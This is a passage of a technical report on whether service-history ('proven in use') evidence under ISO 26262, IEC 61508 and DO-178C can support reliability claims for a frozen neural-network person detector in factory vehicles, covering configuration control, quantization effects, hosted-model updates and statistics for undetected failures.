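Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 contains the rules for road vehicles. The standard grades risk by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers add up the hours that the component, which the clause calls the candidate, has spent in service. They also count incidents, meaning reported failures of the candidate that could have violated a safety goal. The clause asks for 70% classical confidence, which gives these figures if there were no incidents:

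| Level | Highest permitted incident rate per hour | Incident-free hours required |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| ASIL C | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| ASIL B | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

The factory fleet would need 12 years to reach even the ASIL A figure. Carmakers accumulate far more operating hours, and a million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach the ASIL D figure in three years.

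If only hours counted, those cars would reach the ASIL A figure in 11 days. The clause prevents this by counting a vehicle only after its own observation period exceeds the average yearly operating time. This partly answers Daniels and Tudor's objection to pooling, because a fault that takes months to develop has some chance to appear.

Showing the same failure rate takes 2.5 times as many hours at the 95% confidence used in IEC 61508's guidance as it does under ISO 26262. Analog Devices also points out that IEC 61508 uses the formula to show that systematic faults are rare enough, whereas ISO 26262 uses it for random and systematic failures together.

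The clause also requires the manufacturer to keep the candidate under configuration and change management, so that anyone can establish which version accumulated the service hours. Changes for a new application need an analysis of their effect on safety. If the manufacturer changes the candidate for other reasons after the observation period, it must show that the proven-in-use status remains valid. An engineer might do this for a conventional program by tracing which functions a changed line can affect, but retraining a learned component leaves no changed line to trace.

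Evidence accepted under one standard may soon be used under the other. Gofore reports that makers of mobile machinery struggle to find complex sensors developed to IEC 61508, and that the standard's third edition begins to address the use of automotive sensors. If the factory bought a camera system because of its road record, it would be relying on evidence with 70% confidence, gathered mostly on streets.

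### Aviation: service history without a failure rate

DO-178C, published in 2011, assigns each piece of airborne software a level according to how serious its failure would be. The level determines how many development objectives the supplier must meet, but it does not imply a failure rate. DO-178C keeps this position from the previous edition, DO-178B. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quotes the reason given in DO-178B. Its committee had examined methods for estimating the probability of errors left after verification, and concluded that it could not be confident enough in the results of any of them.

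Both editions nevertheless accept product service history as an alternative way to meet some objectives. DO-178B defines it as a contiguous period in which the software operates in a known environment and successive failures are recorded. This is hard to reconcile with the refusal to quantify, because a clean history matters only if it suggests that few errors remain. Ferrell and Ferrell say that the committee avoided the problem by letting applicants argue qualitatively that their history is relevant and sufficient.

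The handbook divides that argument into four areas and provides worksheets of questions for each.

| Area | What the applicant has to establish | A common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reporting | Users reported every problem, and the vendor can tie each report to a software version | Users find a workaround and stop reporting |
| Operation | People used the same functions in the same modes, with similar training and procedures | Of 10,000 copies in service, only 10 were in comparable use |
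| Environment | The software ran on the same or similar hardware, with the same resources and error handling | The new installation uses different parameters or data |
| Time | The unit of exposure suits the function, and the duration has a justification | Flight hours exaggerate the use of a function that runs only during landing |

Updates make these questions harder because some users install a vendor's patch and others do not, so the applicant has to divide the history between versions. A rise in problem reports after a release may also indicate that the vendor tests its changes poorly. DO-178B gave no rule on when a change should restart the count of service time. A later committee discussed minimum durations for ground systems according to their criticality but could not agree on any.

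Service history also covers only part of what the standard requires. DO-178B has 66 objectives for the most critical software, and about 60% of them concern verification. Years of operation can support some of the verification objectives, as well as those for problem reporting and configuration management, but reveal little about how the developer planned the software or assured its quality. Committees tried to draw up tables of the objectives that service history could replace, but never won general acceptance for them. Ferrell and Ferrell therefore advise applicants to look for surviving development records, especially of error-handling tests, because ordinary service exercises that code least.

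They find the approach easiest for simple, less critical systems that have plentiful data and a closely matching environment, and say it may not be appropriate at all for more critical systems. The factory's classifier has plentiful data but is not simple.

The handbook is research, not FAA policy. EUROCAE, the European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, is preparing newer guidance. The responsible working group's page, *COTS Open Source and Service History*, lists a draft report on product service history with a target publication date of 30 June 2027.

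### British nuclear practice

Nuclear engineers can often run statistical tests instead of waiting for evidence from service. These tests use simulated demands drawn from the expected operational profile. The Sizewell B protection system met its target this way. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) notes that IEC 61508 reflects much of its own advice on safety systems. For computer-based systems, it also expects two separate lines of argument, one from the quality of development and one from independent checks on the finished product, which can include statistical testing.

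Ladkin points out that some reactor protection systems suit the method because they reset after every demand. The factory's vehicle could also reset between encounters. The harder problem for the vehicle is simulating demands accurately. A test rig can reproduce a pressure reading exactly, but a rendered image of a person may differ from a real one in ways that affect a neural network's output.

### Ariane 5: a record from a different flight

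The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its engineers had reused inertial reference software that worked on Ariane 4. One function in that software aligned the measuring platform before lift-off and kept running for part of the flight. Running it after lift-off suited Ariane 4's launch sequence but had no purpose on Ariane 5.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A value derived from that speed became too large to store as a 16-bit integer, and the software raised an exception that nothing handled. The backup unit shut down and the active unit, running the same software, failed in the same way. The rocket swung to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, its boosters separated and it self-destructed.

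Reuse on Ariane 5 broke the condition that past and future operational profiles match. More Ariane 4 launches would not have exposed the fault, because the value never grew large enough on Ariane 4's trajectory to cause the failure. The zero-failure rule would have given a better figure after each launch, but none of those figures would have applied to Ariane 5. Ferrell and Ferrell argue that a thorough comparison of either the operations or the environment could have found the fault if it had included the ranges of the input values.

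They consider the failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, during the 1991 Gulf War, harder to foresee. The system's designers expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft, but its operators ran it for days against ballistic missiles. An uncorrected clock error grew during that time until the battery failed to intercept a missile. Nobody had moved the software to a new product, so there was no obvious moment to compare the old use with the new.

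### Therac-25: a record with the failures hidden

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) report that AECL reused software from its earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. AECL left out many of the Therac-20's independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks and relied on software instead.

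One fault appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The software could fail to register the correction, and the beam could then fire at an intensity meant for one type of treatment while the equipment was in position for another.

The Therac-20 contained the same fault. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago linked it to the fuses that students had been blowing when they entered unusual settings on a Therac-20. The protective hardware had stopped the beam each time, so hospitals saw a nuisance rather than a software failure. AECL had excluded software errors from its 1983 safety analysis, partly on the grounds that extensive testing, including use in the field, had reduced them.

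This record did not meet the condition that every failure be detected. AECL also changed the configuration around the software by removing the hardware that had made its failures harmless. Either mistake alone would have weakened the evidence, and together they allowed a hidden software fault to kill people.

The factory could make the same mistake. Suppose its vehicles also have a laser scanner, which stops them for 99 of every 100 people the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 1 person in 1,000, it will miss about 100 people in a year with 100,000 demands, but only one of those misses will lead to a collision. An operator who counts only collisions would conclude that the classifier misses 1 person in 100,000. A customer who bought it for vehicles without a scanner would get 100 times as many misses as they expected from the record.

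### Whether learned components may use these routes

None of the three general standards explicitly excludes learned components from these routes. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That advice does not cover a frozen classifier used to detect people rather than correct faults.

The third edition sorts artificial intelligence into technology classes taken from ISO/IEC TR 5469. Existing functional safety standards can cover class I. They cannot fully cover class II, but engineers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties. For class III, no such methods are known. A deep network that detects people would probably belong in class II.

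The draft scope of Part 3 that IEC circulated in 2025 applies the standard to class I, but its wording on classes II and III is too incomplete to show whether they are covered. IEC says the changes to Part 1 clarify the position of artificial intelligence mainly by referring readers to outside guidance. Part 3 also has guidance on "data-driven systems". The draft's contents list shows that this guidance concerns systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a controller with a table of settings, rather than machine learning.

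Gofore says that the third edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, without going into detail, and that nobody has settled how much statistical testing they need. The provision may not cover the factory's network, because a frozen network on fixed hardware will normally give the same answer to the same image.

The outside guidance does not fill the gap:

| Document | Status | Bearing on evidence from service |
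|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI | Published in 2024 | A technical report, so it sets no requirements and cannot create a route |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | Still in preparation in 2025 | Intended to add requirements and examples |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Has a clause on measures during operation, but none devoted to proven in use |
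| ARP6983/ED-324, on AI in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 | Covers components that finish learning before they enter service, with a focus on how developers build them |

ISO/PAS 8800 and ARP6983/ED-324 help a supplier who wants to use a service record as one part of a larger argument. Both treat the data, training and testing behind a learned component as things to assure, and a count of demands does not cover these. Neither published document in the table gives the hours, demands or confidence level at which a learned component would count as proven in use.

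The supplier of the factory's classifier therefore has to argue from the general routes. The wording of ISO 26262 presents the fewest obstacles, because clause 14 concentrates on incidents, hours and control of changes, all of which a supplier can document for a frozen network. IEC 61508 is harder because it requires a full specification and contains a warning about analogue inputs. In aviation, the service record would leave many development objectives unmet. In all three cases, an assessor has good reason to accept the service record as support for a claim about the failure rate, but little basis in the text for accepting it in place of evidence about how the supplier built and tested the network.

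## What freezing a learned component settles, and what it leaves open

Freezing a component meets part of one of the four conditions behind the zero-failure rule and does little for the other three.

| Condition | What freezing settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged item | The parameters stay the same | The camera, pre-processing, threshold, compiled code and processor can all change |
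| Same operational profile | Nothing | Drift, or a move to another site, alters how often each situation occurs |
| Perfect failure detection | Nothing | Somebody still has to notice the misses |
| Independent demands | One demand cannot alter the parameters that handle the next | All vehicles share the same faults, and software around the network may remember earlier images |

### How behaviour changes when the parameters do not

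Computers round floating-point results, so the order of operations can affect the answer. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that compilers reorder and merge operations to make a network run faster. The compiled network may then classify an image differently from the original, even though the two are mathematically equivalent.

Quantization usually makes a larger difference. To fit a network onto a small processor, engineers often convert its parameters and intermediate values from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. In static quantization, they run a sample of images through the network to choose scale factors for the conversion, then fix those factors. Quantizing a network after training can invalidate properties that engineers verified on the original, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues,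 2024), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured how often this happens. Rane converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four widely used tools, then compared every decision with the original network's. None of the 34 strict 32-bit conversions changed a decision. The 8-bit conversions of two of the image classifiers lost so much accuracy that any test would have caught them. Four conversions of the other two image classifiers stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions.

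In the worst of those four, the converted network corrected 102 of the original's errors on 7,854 images and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the changes nearly cancelled out. These networks chose among a thousand classes, so the percentages do not carry over to a person detector. But 114 new errors is about 1 image in 70, and the factory allows 1 miss in 10,000 demands. Comparing average accuracy is far too coarse to show whether a converted detector still meets that target.

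A frozen network's results can also depend on the processor. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit network with identical scale factors on several processors. Two processors agreed on all 1,000 test images when they used the same low-level routine for integer arithmetic, but on only 958 to 965 when they used different ones. With the 32-bit version, the processors agreed on every image wherever Shin compared them.

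*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that two ARM processors with different instructions for integer arithmetic gave byte-identical outputs on 500 images for each of two networks. Shin had found disagreements between ARM processors that differed in a similar way. The results may conflict because the two studies used different software to run the networks. An engineer therefore cannot predict from the processor's family whether a replacement will behave identically, and has to test it.

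### The configuration record

Cima and colleagues advise treating a trained network as tied to the hardware and software that run it, rather than as an abstract mathematical function. The factory's exposure is therefore evidence about the whole configuration, and its record has to be detailed enough for somebody to rebuild that configuration exactly.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
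| Parameters | A cryptographic hash of the file, which changes if any bit changes | Two releases can carry the same name |
| Camera | Model, lens, firmware, exposure settings, mounting height and angle | The network may receive a different image of the same scene |
| Pre-processing | Code version, resizing, cropping and colour order | In one of Shin's tests, a different way of resizing and cropping cost about nine times as much accuracy as quantization |
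| Numerical precision | Number format, scale factors and calibration images | Rane found that two builds calibrated on different samples of 256 images disagreed on 3.4% of decisions |
| Compiler | Version and all settings, including defaults | One default that permits less precise arithmetic changed 9 of 7,854 decisions |
| Supporting software | Library and driver versions, and which processor actually runs the network | A missing library file made one of Shin's systems switch to a slower processor without an error message |
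| Processor | Model and revision | Different integer routines can give different answers |
| Decision rule | Threshold, number of images combined, and when stored images are cleared | The same scores can lead to a different decision to stop |
| Workload | How many images the processor handles together | Grouping can change the order of the arithmetic |

Even a complete record can miss a fault in how the parts work together. Shin ran a quantized network on a Qualcomm processor, which ignored the supplied scale factors. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, but the network compiled and ran without an error, and every file would have matched its hash.

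### The replay test

A replay test can catch this kind of fault. Engineers store raw camera frames from service and a reference vehicle's outputs for those frames. They feed the same frames to another vehicle, before its pre-processing stage, and compare the network's scores bit for bit, along with the final decisions to stop. The factory could run this test after every installation or repair, and before a vehicle with a replacement processor joins the pooled record. The test bypasses the camera, so the camera needs a separate check, such as photographing a mannequin at a fixed distance.

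A mismatch in the scores may be harmless. Rane's 32-bit conversions altered some scores slightly without changing any decision. But a small shift that changes no decision on the stored frames may still push a score across a threshold on other images, so the operator should treat the vehicle as a different configuration until engineers have explained the mismatch.

The choice of frames affects how many altered builds the test catches. Rane selected the 200 images on which the original network had the smallest gap between its two highest-scoring classes. Forty image-classifier builds changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set, and each of them changed the class of at least one selected image. With 200 random images, the test caught 95% of those builds. For the factory, the most sensitive frames would be those in which the classifier only just detected a person.

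Such frames are useful for detecting that two builds differ, but they are a poor statistical sample because they are deliberately unusual. Li and colleagues also warn that agreement on tested inputs does not by itself limit disagreement on others. If two builds disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 will show no disagreement about 37% of the time. Li and colleagues' method draws random inputs until it can accept or reject a stated limit on the disagreement rate, or reports that the evidence is insufficient. They applied it to small variations around chosen images in 840 cases, with a limit of 1 disagreement in 1,000. The limit was accepted in 817 cases and rejected in 4, and the result was inconclusive in 19.

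The factory could apply the same idea to a random sample of recorded encounters. A new build can miss a person only if the old build also missed them or if the two builds disagree, so:

new build's miss rate ≤ old build's miss rate + rate of disagreement

To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the operator could allow 1 in 20,000 for the old build's misses and 1 in 20,000 for disagreements between the two builds. For 95% classical confidence overall, the first limit takes about 73,800 trials without a miss, and the second takes the same number without a disagreement. The factory's 75,000 demands without a miss would be enough for the first. For the second, the engineers could replay another 73,800 recorded encounters and compare the two builds' outputs, which requires no labels. The calculation applies only while the recordings represent the vehicles' current work.

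### Hosted models

If the factory's supplier ran the classifier on its own servers instead of on the vehicles, the operator would have no parameter file to hash and no control over the processor. Suppliers of large language models already work this way. Their customers' main protection is to pin a version, which means requesting one dated release by name instead of using an alias, a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model.

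*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine suppliers. All nine offered identifiers with a date or version, but only five documented an identifier that customers could pin. One supplier's alias, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Pinning a version guarantees, at best, that the parameters stay the same. The supplier may still change the hidden instructions, safety filters, numerical precision or hardware. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. A stronger guarantee is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

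Pinning also doesn't stop a supplier from withdrawing a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September. A customer who needs a year of failure-free service has to check the model's retirement date before starting to count.

Bit-for-bit replay may fail on a hosted model even when the supplier has changed nothing. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model always chose its highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), which should have made its answers repeatable. But when the server processed eight copies of one prompt together, the answer diverged from the original at the 58th token, although batches of 32 and 128 reproduced it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers also varied with the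 type and number of processors, and that 32-bit arithmetic made this variation almost negligible. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes routines that give bit-identical results on different generations of graphics processor. Suppliers could use these methods, but customers cannot impose them.

Customers can instead look for statistical changes in a model's outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compares the distributions of the answers. In controlled tests, it detected changes of version, quantization and supporting software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers monitored 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected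 changes in 29 of them. They had no confirmed list of changes to check against. Two suppliers declined to give details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

A safety engineer should therefore assume that a hosted model may have changed unless the supplier commits by contract to a fixed configuration and lets someone audit it. Without that commitment, a year of good answers is evidence of how well the supplier managed its service, but only weak evidence about any one component.

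### What is particular to learned components

Engineers can compare a conventional program's output with a written requirement. The National Academies point out that data specify what a learned component should do, and that no dataset covers every possible input. For inputs that fall between the training examples, safety depends on assuming that the network's responses vary smoothly.

The lack of a pixel-level definition of a person matters less for counting failures than for checking a design. The operator can establish whether a person stood in the vehicle's path from what happened in the aisle, without such a definition. Some cases are still borderline, such as an arm reaching out from behind a rack, so the operator needs a labelling rule before the count begins.

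A learned component's errors can also be spread thinly across a very large range of inputs. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can change a network's answer, and so can stickers on real objects. The National Academies report that even the best defended networks are right little more than 70% of the time on a standard benchmark of deliberate attacks. As with hidden modes in conventional software, the service record covers accidental variations, such as a smudge on the lens, but not an attacker's sticker.

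Errors that cluster in rare conditions are a greater threat to the factory's claim, because the failure rate rises if those conditions become common. The National Academies describe this happening to medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used in hospitals with a different mix of patients.

### Adding up reliability cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a way to calculate this effect. They extend an earlier model by some of the same researchers, including Zhao, from simple data to images. The model divides all possible inputs into small cells and adds up the contribution of each:

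λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the component misclassifies a random input from service. For each of the m cells, w is the probability that an input falls in the cell and λ with a subscript is the error rate inside it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. The researchers estimate the size from the smallest distance between examples with different labels.
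2. Estimate each cell's weight from recorded inputs. They place a small, smooth bump of probability on each recorded point and add the bumps together.
3. Estimate each cell's error rate by generating random inputs inside it and counting the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each weight by its error rate, add the results, and combine the uncertainties to obtain an upper limit.

A simplified version for the factory, with four broad categories and invented rates, shows why the weights matter:

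| Situation | Share of demands | Miss rate | Misses per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, bright light | 90% | 1 in 200,000 | 4.5 |
| Standing, dim light | 6% | 1 in 50,000 | 1.2 |
| Crouching, bright light | 3.5% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.7 |
| Crouching, dim light | 0.5% | 1 in 400 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100% | About 1 in 53,000 | 18.9 |

The rarest situation causes two-thirds of the misses. If a new night shift raised its share of demands to 5%, and the share of standing people in bright light fell by the same amount, the total would rise to about 131 misses per million, or 1 in 7,600, and the same frozen network would fail its target. At the original share, a record of 75,000 demands would contain only about 375 from the rarest situation. Even if the network missed none of them, they would support a claim of no better than 1 miss in 125 for that situation, with 95% classical confidence.

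Dong and colleagues first tried the model on artificial data with two numbers per input, dividing the input space into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.49%. Weighting every cell equally gave a lower figure, 0.30%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes where inputs were common. Their published 97.5% upper confidence limit is only slightly above the 0.49% estimate, but it follows from their formula only if the figure they print as a variance is really a standard deviation. If that figure is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

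Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, and each picture in the researchers' simulated underwater vehicle study contained 196,608 values. They used a second neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimated the weights in that smaller space and tested only a random selection of cells around existing pictures. The result therefore depends on how well the compression preserves whatever causes errors. For one set of small photographs, each cell took almost seven seconds to test, so a single computer could test about 13,000 a day.

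A more serious weakness is that when a cell contains no labelled example, the model treats the network's most frequent answer there as correct. If the factory's classifier always missed people crouching in dim light, and nobody had photographed anyone doing so, those cells would appear almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having people label such regions. They also concede that the independence they assume between estimates is hard to justify, and that training data often do not match the operational profile.

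The later version adds tests on a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training the vehicle's network to resist small image changes reduced its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that such a loss can make a component less reliable overall. For the factory, the model would be most useful for finding situations where the operator needs more evidence. Its assumptions are too uncertain for it to replace a count of demands when the target is 1 miss in 10,000.

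### Is a frozen network software like any other?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, state that AI is software and that safety-critical AI needs the same level of assurance as other safety-critical software. The zero-failure rule supports this view because it counts failures regardless of their origin. A frozen classifier that processes each image independently may even suit the rule better than many conventional programs, because it has no counter that could overflow or date handling that could fail on 29 February.

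Winther and Fredriksen argue that testing a component without examining its inner workings offers limited assurance. They do not treat a good record as enough, and prefer to leave safety to a separate conventional function. In the factory, a laser scanner would prevent collisions, so a mistake by the classifier would usually cause a delay rather than an injury. This is sound advice for very strict targets, but it is less persuasive as an objection to service evidence for the factory's target, which the fleet can gather enough evidence to support.

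The better argument against equal treatment is that a learned component may depend on features of one site that are missing at the next. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. The factory's classifier might similarly depend on the yellow lines beside every aisle. No number of demands in that factory would reveal this dependence, and the classifier could start missing people in a warehouse with a bare concrete floor. Conventional software can have hidden dependencies too, as the cases of GPS jamming showed, but an engineer with the source code has a reasonable chance of finding them. Nobody can yet inspect a large network's parameters and list everything it relies on.

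A frozen network's record therefore deserves about the same weight as a conventional program's at the site where it accumulated, provided the configuration is controlled. It deserves less at a new site, where the supplier should expect to collect new demands before making the same claim.

### What long field records would have to show

Long service records from products such as neural-network engine misfire detectors, driver-assistance cameras and locked medical algorithms would test how well such evidence transfers. But a product's years on the market do not establish its failure rate, and failures go unseen for different reasons in each product.

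A misfire detector's false alarm sends the driver to a workshop, which creates a warranty record, but a misfire it overlooks may leave no trace. An attentive driver usually brakes when a driver-assistance camera misses an obstacle, so collision counts understate the camera's misses, just as the Therac-20's blown fuses concealed its software fault. A diagnosis missed by a medical algorithm may come to light months later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software.

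Waymo's mileage spans successive software releases, so it cannot give the failure rate of one frozen network. When Dong and colleagues looked for a safety target for underwater vehicles, they lacked a different kind of evidence, historical data on how often human divers and remote operators make mistakes. A buyer who is told that a component has a long service record should ask the supplier how many demands and known misses each configuration has had, and how anyone would have found out about other misses.

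## Recording demands and detecting failures

A supplier can tell a buyer how many demands its component has faced, and how many it missed, only if it planned how to record them before service began. Maintenance logs rarely contain enough detail to reconstruct an encounter months later.

Salako and Muhammad describe a logging scheme for an automated car in which a monitor either allows each planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Adapted to the factory, the procedure has five steps:

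1. Define a demand, including when it begins and ends.
2. Log every demand with the configuration, the inputs, the output and the conditions.
3. Decide afterwards what the right output was, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Compare the two and classify any failure.
5. Count only the demands within a stated slice of the operating domain.

### Logging every encounter

The factory might count each encounter as one demand, which begins when a person within ten metres is in the vehicle's path and ends when the path has been clear for five seconds.

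Something other than the classifier has to start the recording. If the classifier's own alarms start it, the log will contain only the people it detected, so even a very poor classifier's log will show no missed detections. The factory could use its laser scanners or ceiling cameras instead.

Each entry needs the configuration's identifier, the camera images, the vehicle's speed, and tags for place, shift and lighting. Salako and Muhammad accept that such full logging is not always practical, but they cite the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large American field trial of connected-vehicle warnings, as a precedent. Researchers in that trial recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added details such as road layout, lighting and weather. The factory's task is smaller, since 100,000 encounters a year at 20 seconds each amount to about 560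 hours of video.

### Deciding what the right output was

Sometimes reviewers can tell what the right answer was from what happened next. If the car's monitor allows a manoeuvre and nothing else intervenes, the later recording shows whether the manoeuvre was safe. Salako and Muhammad call this a factual label.

If the monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next. A car that brakes and avoids a collision might have avoided it without braking. Reviewers must use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which gives a counterfactual label. One method is to record simulated runs without the monitor and replay them with it. Another is to calculate the path a real car would have taken, sometimes including other drivers' likely reactions. Both methods depend on a model, so the label may be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not account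 for that possible error.

The reviewers should apply the rule without seeing the classifier's output, which might influence them. Five invented entries show how the factory's log would work, for a slice covering the main aisles on the day shift:

| Place and shift | What happened | Right output and its basis | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle, day | The classifier missed a person, who stepped aside | Stop: the video shows the person in the path | One demand, one miss |
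| Main aisle, day | The vehicle stopped for a person who was crossing | Stop: reconstructed from both speeds before braking | One demand, correct |
| Main aisle, day | The vehicle stopped for a shadow | Continue: the video shows nobody | A needless stop, but no demand |
| Main aisle, day | The classifier missed a person who was crossing, and the scanner stopped the vehicle | Stop: reconstructed, because the scanner changed what followed | One demand, one miss |
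| Loading bay, night | The vehicle stopped for a person | Stop: the video shows the person in the path | Outside the slice |

The slice therefore contains three demands and two misses. An operator who counted every stop as a success would have counted the stop for the shadow as one. Recording the type of failure also matters because omitting it can make a Bayesian conclusion too optimistic, as Salako and Muhammad show.

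Their example ends with 50,000 invocations in one slice, including two missed interventions and two needless ones. Dividing the two misses by 50,000 gives a miss rate of 1 in 25,000 invocations. But most invocations need no intervention. If only 1,000 needed one, the monitor missed 1 in 500 of those. The factory avoids this problem by counting only encounters with a person in the path.

Slices need to be defined so that a small change in conditions doesn't split one encounter between two of them. In Salako and Muhammad's sample log, a car's speed briefly rises from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second during one approach, which puts a single invocation in the neighbouring slice. The factory could assign each whole encounter to the slice in which it began.

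The operator should also choose how to slice the service record before seeing the results. If the year's only two misses happened in the loading bay, excluding the bay afterwards would produce a clean record only because the boundary was chosen to leave out the failures. The operator should instead ban vehicles from the bay and start a new count.

### How a count can mislead

When the factory's classifier misses a person who comes to no harm, there may be no record of the failure. Ferrell and Ferrell's worksheets include a question about products that keep running with wrong results and give no sign of failure. The classifier can fail this way because its output is the same for a missed person as for an empty aisle.

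People may not report every failure they notice. Ferrell and Ferrell observe that some vendors do not require users to report a problem more than once, so forty failures of the same kind could become one entry. They suggest comparing problem reports with service calls and warranty claims.

Backups such as the factory's scanner or an alert driver also hide failures, so engineers must log the classifier's output before the vehicle combines it with the scanner's. Ladkin adds that one failure can mask another and that engineers must record both. If a vehicle's brakes fail just as its classifier misses a person, the repair report will probably mention only the brakes.

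Suppliers can also overstate exposure by estimating it from sales. If 100 of the 500 vehicles spent the year in storage, the fleet had about 80,000 encounters, not 100,000. A claimed 30,000 failure-free demands would then be about 24,000, which supports a rate of at most 1 miss in 8,000 with 95% classical confidence. DO-178B calls for a contiguous period of service partly to stop applicants from leaving out periods when the software was dormant or working badly.

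A large number of encounters at one site may include little variety. The factory's 30,000 encounters might involve the same 60 workers in the same jackets, and would then provide little evidence of how the component would perform with a new colleague.

Salako and Muhammad studied a related problem in which the chance of failure depends on the previous outcome. They calculated the lowest Bayesian probability that the failure probability was below 1 in 100, given the assessor's stated beliefs. When the assessor had some doubt that outcomes were independent, this lowest probability rose with the first failure-free demands but eventually fell towards zero as more followed. A very long run without failures might mean only that easy conditions had persisted. The operator should therefore report how many sites, people and seasons the demands came from, as well as the number of demands. If there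 were few sites, people or seasons, the operator should collect demands in more varied conditions.

### Correcting for failures nobody noticed

Suppose staff notice each missed stop with probability d, regardless of the circumstances. If the classifier misses a person with probability p, a demand adds a miss to the record with probability pd. For a record with no misses, the zero-failure rule becomes:

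(1 − pd)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

The highest miss rate still compatible with the record at confidence C is therefore:

p ≈ −ln(1 − C) / nd

If staff notice half of the misses, 30,000 demands with no recorded miss are equivalent to only 15,000 with perfect detection, so at 95% classical confidence they support a claim of at most 1 miss in 5,000 demands. A classifier with that miss rate would miss about six people in 30,000 demands. Staff would notice three of those misses on average, with a 5% chance of noticing none.

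The same record supports the original claim of 1 in 10,000 with only 78% confidence. Raising that to 95% takes 60,000 demands, because the operator has to divide the usual requirement by d. The same division applies to the chi-squared formula for records with failures. If the operator counted only collisions, and the scanner prevented 99 in 100 of them, d would be 0.01. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would then take 3 million demands, or 30 years of fleet operation.

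A single value of d can hide large differences between places. Suppose staff notice 90% of misses in the main aisles but only 10% in the storage area, where four-fifths of the misses occur. Overall, they notice 26%. After 30,000 demands with no recorded misses, an operator who measured detection only in the main aisles would claim 1 miss in 9,000, when the record supports only 1 in 2,600.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, conclude that software testers may still be able to show very low failure probabilities when some failures go unobserved. However, they cannot necessarily reach as high a confidence as they want without very strong assumptions about how they detect failures.

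In a simple Bayesian example, an assessor thinks it equally likely that the classifier never misses anyone or misses 1 person in 1,000. The assessor also gives a 10% probability, whichever is true, that a fault in the logging system prevents it from recording any misses. However long the system runs with no recorded misses, the probability that the classifier never misses cannot exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Only a check of the logging system can raise that probability further.

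### Auditing detection with planted cases

Engineers can measure d by creating misses and counting how many get recorded. They might block the classifier's stop command while a slow vehicle approaches a mannequin, with the scanner still working as a safeguard. If staff review video, the engineers can add clips of known misses to the review queue. With either method, the staff must not know which misses the engineers planted.

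If staff notice all k planted misses, the engineers can claim a detection probability of at least d with confidence C when:

k ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln d

For a detection probability of at least 90%, this gives 29 planted misses at 95% classical confidence. But the final claim can now be wrong because of either the audit or the service record. To keep 95% confidence overall, the operator can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which gives these figures for the factory's target:

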